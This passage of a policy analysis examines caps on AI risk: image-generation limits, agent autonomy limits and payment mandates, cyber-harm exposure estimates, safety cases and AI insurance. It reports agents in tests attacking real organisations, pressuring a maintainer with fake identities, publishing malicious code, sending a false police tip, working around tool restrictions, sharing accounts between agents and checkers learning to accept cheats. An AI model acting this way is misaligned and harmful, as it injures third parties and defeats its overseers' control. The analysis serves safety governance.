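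Newer rules therefore deal with the images instead of the users. The United States and the UK now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, while the EU has no fixed deadline. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes. These rules could greatly reduce the number of people who see an image. But one viewer who knows the victim may do more damage than a thousand strangers, so the rules help her less if her classmates have already seen the picture.

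### The case for a stricter cap

A defender of caps could reply that X chose a weak one. Paying subscribers provide a name and a card number, so the police can find them and victims can sue them, which should deter abuse. This argument has some merit. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) describes a lawsuit xAI filed in July against a user whom it accused of making sexual images of children with Grok.

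But the 839 users in the later study abused Grok in public while the paywall was in force, so most were presumably paying subscribers. Payment details also help the police only if the company passes on useful information. Harrison Dupré reports that the US clearing house for reports of child abuse material has said more than 90% of xAI's reports were unusable because they lacked key details.

The argument about volume is stronger. In cybercrime, one attack can do more harm than thousands of others, but 86% of the abusive conversations Fontana and colleagues found had a single target. The harm should therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of images, as it does with prescription renewals, so halving the images should spare about half the victims.

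If X had capped Grok's account at its output before the craze, about 35,000 images a day across all users, Grok would have made 311,762 images over the nine days instead of 4.4 million. If 41% had still been sexualised images of women, the number of those images would have fallen by 93%, from 1.8 million to about 128,000. The real reduction might have been smaller, since determined abusers could have made a larger share of the images allowed under the cap, and others could have moved to Grok's app.

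Such a cap would set a maximum on the number of new images from one source, which the paywall never did, but it would not limit copies of those images. It would also count every image equally, whatever the image showed. If 0.5% of the capped output had shown sexualised children, as in the Center's sample, Grok would still have posted about 1,600 such images in nine days. The only acceptable number of those images is zero, and a cap on volume can reach zero only by switching off the image generator.

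## Limits on what AI agents may do without approval

Grok posted its images on X without anyone at xAI approving them first. Many companies now give AI agents similar freedom with email, software and money. An autonomy cap restricts that freedom. It is the cap on AI that most resembles a transaction limit, because it can apply to every action an agent takes. When the action is a purchase, the cap can set the exact maximum loss. But most agent actions have no price. During tests in the summer of 2026, several agents attacked real organisations, and a spending limit would have made little difference.

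### What an agent is given

The model in an agent writes a command, such as opening a file or sending a message, the software around it runs the command, and the model reads the result before choosing the next one. The owner can therefore set limits in the software, on four things in particular:

| What the agent gets | A typical limit | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, such as a database or an email account | Read-only access, so it can look at records but not change them | Reveal what it reads, if another tool can send messages |
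| Credentials, such as passwords and API keys | A login that opens one project | Damage anything in that project |
| A budget for purchases or computing | $50 per task | Anything that costs less than $50 |
| Running time | A time-out after 30 minutes | 900 actions, at one every two seconds |

The owner can also require the software to hold certain actions, such as deleting a file or paying a bill, until a person approves them.

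Software can enforce any of these limits by refusing a forbidden action whatever the model writes, or the owner can instruct the model not to attempt it. An instruction is quicker to write and covers situations that no programmer foresaw, but it works only if the agent follows it. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers of AI agents at IBM and found that they typically relied on written instructions to define what an agent should not do. One developer conceded that such constraints "are not really constraints".

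### Payments with a signed limit

In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets an agent prove to a shop and a payment company that its owner agreed to a purchase. The proof is a mandate, a short digital document the owner signs.

Suppose a woman asks her agent to find running shoes. The agent picks a pair, and the shop returns a basket that lists the shoes, the shop's name and the total, $80. Her phone shows her the basket and, if she approves, signs it with a secret key, producing a number that depends on both the key and the basket's exact text. The payment company can check that the number matches the text without knowing the key. If the agent changed $80 to $800 or substituted another shop, the check would fail and the company would refuse to pay, so she can lose at most $80 on this mandate.

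AP2 also lets an owner sign in advance and have the agent buy later, within conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline. A man might authorise up to four concert tickets at no more than $150 each, before midnight on Friday. His largest possible loss is 4 × $150 = $600, calculated the same way as the ceiling for Australia's sandbox. If he set a maximum price per ticket but no number of tickets, only his card limit would stop the agent from buying more.

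The ceilings of separate mandates add up. If an owner has k mandates that have not expired, and C is the most that each one allows, then:

total loss ≤ C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₖ

Five mandates for $600 could cost him $3,000, unless his card has a lower limit.

Mastercard and Visa announced their own schemes, Agent Pay and Intelligent Commerce, in April 2025. Both give the agent a token to use in place of the card number, so it never holds the number itself. The cardholder can set conditions on the agent's spending and withdraw its permission without replacing the card.

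These schemes meet the five conditions about as well as contactless cards do. The loss is in dollars, and it falls on the cardholder or the bank. A copy of a signed mandate is worthless once the payment company has recorded the original as used. The agent can't raise its own limit unless it gains access to the signing key or the payment company's systems. That kind of breach made the prepaid-card thefts possible.

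But the maximum limits only the payment. An agent with $80 to spend could book a train for the wrong day and make its owner miss a job interview, or rent a server and use it to attack a stranger. A computing budget has the same weakness. At the price that partners paid for Mythos Preview, $50 buys at most 400,000 output tokens. That is enough for 4,000 commands of 100 tokens each, about three-quarters of the 5,317 used by the hacker who broke into at least nine Mexican organisations.

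### An agent with an open internet connection

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models that had to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes what some agents did outside the simulation.

The agents ran inside virtual machines that kept them separate from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. AISI deliberately left internet access open so that the agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. It also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed clearly necessary for models trained to behave well. No system monitored the runs as they happened.

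AISI catalogued 19 actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

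The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledged that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant. The software project's own rule that a person must approve outside code stopped the attack. AISI had no equivalent check on what its agents sent out. The user cap on Mythos 5 didn't help either, because it was meant to admit trusted testers like AISI.

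The actions began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and AISI has begun building both finer controls on that access and monitoring that can block an action during a run. It also checks more carefully that each task has a permitted solution. In some of the July runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to treat going beyond the task as the only way to succeed, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

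A clearer warning might not have been enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, if the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) reported in October that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. An outright ban might have worked better than a statement of fact, but an owner would be unwise to rely on a ban alone.

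Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same simulations. They also remarked more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do elsewhere.

### Tests that reached other companies

Anthropic discovered in July that a configuration mistake had left Claude connected to the internet in some of its own tests, which everybody thought were offline. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic counted four incidents, all in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. As in AISI's exercise, the models ran without the usual cyber safeguards.

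These incidents did cause damage. Fortune (2026) reported that in one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in the hour or so it was available. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model obtained and used that company's credentials. In another incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before stopping on its own. A cap of 100 targets, chosen at random from the 9,000, would have left the model about a 1% chance of reaching that company. Disconnecting the test from the internet would have reduced the chance to zero.

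Anthropic paused its evaluations and added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company also had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no others as serious as the four incidents.

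OpenAI's agents caused the July break-in at Hugging Face, which then could not get Anthropic's models to help it respond. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model planned and carried out the attack by themselves. OpenAI's test environment was not isolated enough to contain them, and the company's monitoring was so limited that it learned of the attack only a week later. Forlini reports that OpenAI then paused the training of new models for two weeks, monitored its agents more closely, isolated its tests better and deactivated the unreleased model. The pause and further safety work delayed Astra by several weeks.

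AISI stresses that nobody can buy the models in the configurations it tested. Commercial versions have filters against hacking, which would probably have prevented some of these attacks. But customers' agents often have internet access and valid passwords, and they can cause trouble without hacking.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was working on a routine assignment to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a killing.

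The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after Claude sent the form. The police called the delay, which they put at two months, "unacceptable".

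Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described this and similar cases. Claude had run commands on a server through a flaw in the server's software, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and notified each agency. It has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations and is changing how it trains Claude.

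Some limits were in place, including restrictions on the tool and the data, but Claude could send the false tip without a person's approval. A spending limit would not have prevented this, because submitting a form is free. A limit on the number of forms would have worked only if it were zero, because Claude needed to send only one.

Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", Claude's tendency to work around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. This makes an agent harder to limit than a cardholder. Most people whose card is refused give up the purchase or pay another way. An agent that is refused may try many alternatives in a few minutes, possibly including some that its owner never thought to block.

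### Limiting what an agent can reach

An autonomy cap can still limit the harm from actions that have no price, if the agent can affect only things whose loss the owner can estimate. If a company lets an agent edit only one folder, backs up that folder every night, and blocks all outside connections, the agent could delete every file, but the company would lose at most a day's work. That limit holds regardless of the agent's skill or intentions, provided the agent cannot get around the restrictions or reach the backups.

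An AI agent with an email account has no fixed ceiling on the harm it can cause. A message can contain a confidential document, a libel or a false report to the police, and the harm depends on who reads it. The owner could limit the agent to ten messages a day or to colleagues' addresses. Either limit would make serious harm less likely, but one message to a colleague could still contain malicious code that spreads through the company.

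How long harmful actions go unnoticed also matters. AISI took about three days to notice what its agents were doing, OpenAI a week, and Anthropic much longer in the Philadelphia case. An agent that acts once every two seconds can take about 130,000 actions in three days and 300,000 in a week. Blocking an action before it happens does not depend on anyone noticing in time, although a classifier that decides what to block will sometimes be wrong.

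### When many agents work together

Companies increasingly run agents in teams. If each of 256 agents may spend $50, the team can spend at most $12,800, and the owner can lower that maximum by making them share one account with a smaller limit. The maximum holds even if the agents conspire. The team's risk of misbehaviour can't be calculated by simply adding up each agent's risk, because one agent's behaviour can affect another's.

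In July, AISI saw an example among agents that were not supposed to be working together. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found the accounts and used them. A time-out would have stopped the first agent, but its accounts would still have been available to later agents.

That one case doesn't show how often agents influence each other, but even a moderate effect would matter in a large team. Suppose an agent working alone has a 2% chance of cheating, for example by faking a test result, and that seeing another agent get away with it raises the chance to 20%. About five of the 256 agents would cheat if none had seen a successful cheat, and about 51 would if all of them had. An owner who accepted the 2% rate after testing each agent separately would have badly underestimated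 the team's risk.

Misconduct that spreads between agents could also weaken the common safeguard of having a second agent check the first. Suppose an agent cheats on 2% of tasks and the checker wrongly accepts 10% of the cheats, so that 0.2% of tasks end in an undetected cheat. If the checker learns from the cheating it sees and starts to accept 90% of cheats, the figure rises to 1.8%, close to the 2% expected with no checker.

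A limit on the whole group avoids these problems if the software counts all the agents' actions in one place. Australia's rules apply the A$5 million total to a firm and its related companies together for a similar reason. For agents, the natural place is their shared network connection, where the owner can restrict which sites any of them may contact. That restriction applies no matter how the agents influence each other, but it does not control what they do on the permitted sites.

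### How often developers limit their agents

The IBM developers described many kinds of limits and checks, but few mentioned any particular one:

| Limit or check | Developers who described it, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Fixed steps, responses or output formats | 15 |
| Checking the agent's work, often with another model | 14 |
| Control over which data and tools it may access | 9 |
| Narrower or fewer tools | 8 |
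| Approval or revision by a person | 7 |
| Easier or narrower goals | 5 |
| Time-outs | 3 |

Human approval, the limit that governance proposals emphasise most, came up in only a fifth of the interviews. More of the products may have required it, because Lee and colleagues asked each developer to analyse one risk that the team had tried to reduce, and a developer who discussed data leaks might never have mentioned approvals. The participants also all came from one company and had already worked on such risks, so developers elsewhere may well do less to reduce them.

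The interviews are better evidence about why limits are unpopular. Of the 35 developers, 22 said safeguards added engineering costs, 12 that they hurt the agent's performance, 10 that they competed with business priorities, and nine that there was too little time. One developer told Lee and colleagues, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Customers want an agent to finish jobs unattended, and a competitor with fewer restrictions can offer that sooner.

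Some limits are still worth keeping. IBM's security team noticed when another of the company's developers had an agent that tried to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a computer. An agent without permission to delete files could not do that damage, and many useful agents never need that permission.

Approvals use up the time that the agent was supposed to save. If a task takes 200 actions and a person needs 15 seconds to judge each one, the approvals take 50 minutes. Reviewing only the ten riskiest would take two and a half minutes. But somebody has to decide beforehand which actions are risky, and a form on a police website looks much like the harmless forms that agents fill in all day.

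People also pay less attention when nearly every request is fine. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer has to approve 999 for each one they should refuse, and may well stop reading them. Utah's prescription pilot avoids much of the work of checking in its last phase by having doctors review only a sample of renewals, but most of the mistakes they would have caught by reviewing every renewal will then reach a pharmacy.

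Some developers avoid the choice by making actions reversible, so the agent can work without interruption and a person can undo its mistakes later. This suits edits to a document or changes to a database with good backups. Two of these developers pointed out that some actions cannot be undone. Anthropic could withdraw the malicious package that Mythos 5 published, but 15 systems had already installed it.

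## An estimate of how far access limits reduce expected cyber harm

An access limit that sets no maximum on harm may still be worth having if it prevents enough harm on average. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimated that reduction in dollars for cyberattacks. They wanted a common measure for AI companies' safety rules, which describe dangerous abilities in terms that are hard to compare. They estimated how much harm a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add in a year under several kinds of access. The estimate was more than 200 times lower for trusted access than for public access, but that result rests largely on numbers they chose themselves.

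### Attempts, success and harm

For each kind of attack, the harm expected in a year is:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Anterola and colleagues start from an outside estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, and they divide that sum among ten kinds of attack. They assume that a publicly available model would increase the number of attempts by 2% to 20%, depending on the kind of attack, and they assign the extra attempts a separate probability of success.

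For ransomware against large companies, the estimate starts with 50,000 attempts a year. AI adds 10%, or 5,000 attempts. If 60% of those succeed and each success costs $4 million, the added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year. The total for all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion a year.

The 60% comes from a later round of the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts, up from three. The simulated network had no defenders, so that rate is probably too high for a real company. The same paper also multiplies the chances of completing each stage of such an attack and gets only 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues do not resolve this sevenfold difference. The lower figure would reduce the estimated harm from attacks on large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion, but the total would still exceed $50 billion.

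### The exposure multiplier

To estimate harm under other kinds of access, they multiply the public figure by an exposure multiplier, s. Public access has a multiplier of 1. For the rest:

s = A × C × T × D + L

| Letter | Meaning | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| A, actor access | Share of attackers who get in | Vetting users |
| C, capability retention | Share of the model's ability they can still use | Filters on dangerous subjects |
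| T, throughput | How much use they can make of it | Rate limits |
| D, detection failure | Chance that monitoring misses them | Monitoring and bans |
| L, leakage | Use that escapes all these controls | Security against theft |

Suppose 10% of attackers get access, filters leave them 60% of the model's ability, rate limits allow them half the use they want, and monitoring misses 30% of them. With no leakage, s is 0.10 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.009, so attackers would do 0.9% of the harm they could do with public access.

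Multiplying lets several mediocre controls count as a very good one, which is reasonable only if they fail independently. Attackers who can fool a vetting team are probably also better than average at hiding from monitors. If monitoring missed everyone who gained access, s would rise to 0.03. The formula also assumes that halving an attacker's use halves the harm, but the documented intrusions don't support that assumption.

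The annual results for a Mythos-level model are:

| Access | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted access | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Developer's own staff only | Close to 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Open weights score above 1 because users can remove the safeguards and build the model into attack software.

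### Trusted access, tier by tier

The multiplier for trusted access depends on which of five tiers the attacker is in, from unskilled criminals to states. The estimate assumes that vetting admits 1% of attackers in the lowest tier but nearly all of those in the highest, because a state can pose convincingly as a legitimate customer.

| Tier | Typical attacks | Harm with public access | Multiplier | Harm with trusted access |
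|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing, common malware | $26.40 billion | 0.001 | $26 million |
| 2 | Business email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $23.25 billion | 0.005 | $116 million |
| 3 | Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $18.00 billion | 0.009 | $162 million |
| 4 | Attacks through unknown flaws or software suppliers | $0.24 billion | 0.045 | $11 million |
| 5 | Attacks on critical infrastructure or a whole country | $0.01 billion | 0.090 | $1 million |
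| Total | | $67.90 billion | | $316 million |

About half of the remaining harm comes from the third tier, so the total is very sensitive to that tier's multiplier. If the multiplier were 0.047 instead of 0.009 and the other four tiers were unchanged, the third tier would cause $846 million of harm and the total would reach $1 billion.

That change is smaller than it may sound. The five multipliers fit a pattern in which filters, rate limits and monitoring together cut harm to 9% of its unrestricted level in every tier, and vetting admits 10% of third-tier attackers. Under that pattern, the total reaches $1 billion if vetting instead admits about half of them. The third tier consists of organised criminals, some of whom could set up a plausible security consultancy to pass vetting.

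A little leakage has the same effect. If the controls in every tier failed to prevent 1% of the harm possible with public access, the total would rise by $679 million, to about $1 billion. A one-in-200 chance that someone published the weights at the start of the year would also bring the total to about $1 billion, if harm then rose to the open-weight figure. The first-day intrusion into Mythos Preview makes it hard to assume leakage is negligible.

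### The 1.5% target

The $1 billion benchmark comes from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Dividing $1 billion by $67.9 billion gives 0.0147, so a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to stay under the benchmark. For a $500 million benchmark, the target is about 0.74%.

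Both targets depend on the $500 billion starting figure, which has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Exposure could be as high as 7.4% at the low end of that range and still meet the $1 billion benchmark, but it would have to fall to 0.74% at the high end.

The comparison with the law is also loose, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. SB 53's $1 billion threshold applies to harm from one incident, while their estimate adds up harm over a whole year. A hundred thousand phishing thefts of $10,000 each would total $1 billion, even though none of them would be a catastrophe.

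The target is most useful as something for auditors to check. A company can call almost any application form "trusted access", but to show that it had removed 98.5% of the exposure, it would need evidence, including how often identity checks pass impostors, how often users evade monitoring, and how many accounts thieves take over. No existing body can demand such audits from every developer. Without them, Anterola and colleagues consider only internal use clearly acceptable for the most advanced models.

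### How much weight the estimate can bear

Anterola and colleagues repeatedly acknowledge that the multipliers are assumptions. They also chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion. Their firmest conclusion is that expected harm under public access exceeds $1 billion, because this holds even with the lowest starting figure.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025), one of their sources, shows how to test such numbers. It estimates the damage from ten criminal gangs that each attempt 200 attacks a year. With a 6.4% success rate and $0.8 million of damage per success, the total is about $102 million. The researchers checked this estimate by calculating the gangs' ransom income, which came to about $210,000 per member before costs, and judged that plausible. A developer could similarly test its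 vetting by sending in fake applicants and counting how many pass.

A more serious problem for judging caps is that the estimate compares a Mythos-level model with a world that has no AI. Most of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, email fraud and other attacks that don't require an exceptional model. A model that never completed the simulated network attack would still add $49.9 billion, and one at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would add $55.9 billion. If criminals can already use a model as good as GPT-5.5, releasing Mythos Preview to everyone adds about $12 billion, and restricting it prevents at most that much. The $0.32 billion covers only harm done with the restricted model, and criminals can still use its competitors.

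The estimate also sets the defensive benefits of AI to zero. Anterola and colleagues tested how much this matters for public access. If defenders' use of AI cancelled 75% of the added harm in the two lowest tiers, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. Cancelling all of it would leave about $18 billion, which is still far above the benchmark. Ignoring defence also distorts the comparison between kinds of access, because less access always looks better when the benefits of access aren't counted. For example, the estimate leaves out the repairs that Glasswing partners made with Mythos Preview.

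Finally, the result is an average and gives no maximum. The most severe kind of attack, a compromise on a national scale, costs an average of $10 billion per success. The assumed figures imply that a publicly available model would cause one about every 4,200 years, and a model under trusted access one about every 46,000. Such attacks add only about $200,000 a year to the trusted-access total, but a single one would cost more than 30 times that entire total. Cyber losses also appear to be heavy-tailed, so the worst case could be much larger than $10 billion.

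### Measuring delay

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) estimates the effect of safeguards from how long they delay an attacker. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical developer worried about novices who have less than $30,000 and would need at least two weeks to attempt something very harmful.

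The developer first pays a red team, people who try to defeat the safeguards, and records how long they take to get each forbidden answer. It then adds that time to the attack. If an attacker needs r answers and could use Q of them a day, then:

time needed = r / Q + time spent evading safeguards

Getting 60 answers at two a day takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards takes an extra day per answer, the attack takes 90 days. Suppose half of would-be attackers would spend a month on it, but only a tenth would spend three months. The safeguards then reduce the number who finish by 80%, even though all of them could eventually get every answer.

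Account bans count as further delay. The red team keeps its accounts, but the developer tells the team whenever it would have been banned and adds a time penalty. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. If a ban follows every ten answers and a new account takes three days, an attacker who needs 60 answers loses another 15 days.

An advantage of this approach over choosing a multiplier is that a developer can measure much of the delay before release and keep measuring it afterwards. The approach also shows how a fast response helps. The hypothetical developer repairs known weaknesses every day and promises to deal with any larger problem within a month, restricting access if necessary. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three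 months to pass the acceptable level, so a response within a month would come in time.

They call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and say such a case is hard to make where a few requests can do great harm. A one-month grace period does not help against thieves who start taking data within hours. Bans may also delay attackers much less in practice, because a banned attacker can buy a replacement account from a reseller instead of spending three days opening one. The developer cannot lawfully test some ways of regaining access, such as buying stolen accounts, and must rely on expert judgement.

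The upper bound in the safety case applies to expected harm. Its inputs are meant to be cautious enough that the true average harm is unlikely to be higher than the estimate.

### What an insurer's limit covers

Insurers do set real maximums on their own payments. A liability policy usually has a limit for each event and an aggregate limit for the whole year. If those limits are $5 million and $10 million, the insurer pays $5 million for an accident that causes $80 million in losses. The customer and the people it harmed bear the other $75 million. The limit holds because the insurer loses only what the contract obliges it to pay.

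Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists one from Armilla with a limit of $25 million and one from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company with a limit of $50 million. The larger would cover only a twentieth of a $1 billion loss. Neither company has two full years of experience with such policies, so there is little evidence yet about how much they will have to pay in claims.

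Other insurers have moved towards paying nothing. Ordinary business policies used to cover many AI losses because they did not mention AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how that began to change in January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions. One removes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies, which normally pay when a business hurts someone or damages their property. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the exclusion's definition of generative AI covers any trained system that can create content or responses, including computer code.

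aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that the insurer WR Berkley proposed a broader exclusion for claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had no immediate plans to do so. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* says Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers made similar requests, and that state regulators approved more than 80% of them.

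Approval of an exclusion does not show how many customers have lost cover. That may stay unclear until policies come up for renewal, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Other policies may still cover some losses. For example, a cyber or property policy might cover a company whose business is interrupted by a failed logistics system, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

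An exclusion protects the insurer completely but may leave victims worse off. If an uninsured start-up with $2 million in assets causes $80 million of damage, its victims can recover at most $2 million from it. Losing cover might make the start-up more careful, but it would not cap the damage the start-up could cause.

### One failure and a thousand claims

Insurers can usually survive large individual claims because most customers don't have accidents at the same time. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a $25 million limit and a 1% chance of a full claim in a given year. The insurer should expect ten claims totaling $250 million. If the claims are independent, the chance of more than 20 is well under 1%.

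Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same AI model, and the only danger is a 1% chance each year that the model fails for everyone. The expected cost is still $250 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $25 billion in one year out of 100. Although the limit on each policy holds in both cases, the $25 billion loss in the second could bankrupt the insurer.

In a smaller example from Lyons, a badly adjusted AI inspection system passes a whole production run of faulty goods, so one defect leads to thousands of identical claims. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss from a single customer, but could not easily price a mistake by an AI provider that affected many customers at once. Leung and colleagues found no product on the market that covers this combined risk. They think customers would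 not accept a premium high enough to pay for the worst case.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) judges the danger to be currently low, or manageable through exclusions, because most companies still use AI for fairly narrow tasks. It expects that to change quickly as businesses come to depend on a few developers and give AI more important work.

An insurer can limit its own exposure by counting customers, as Australia's first fintech sandbox did. If it covers no more than 200 users of any one model, at $25 million each, a failure of that model can cost the insurer at most $5 billion. This works only if different models fail separately. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning from the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that losses can be correlated even when customers use different providers. Copying between developers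 could be one reason. If Moonshot's Kimi K3 picked up a fault from the Claude answers in its training data, customers of both companies could claim at the same time, and an insurer that had counted them separately could owe twice what it had planned for.
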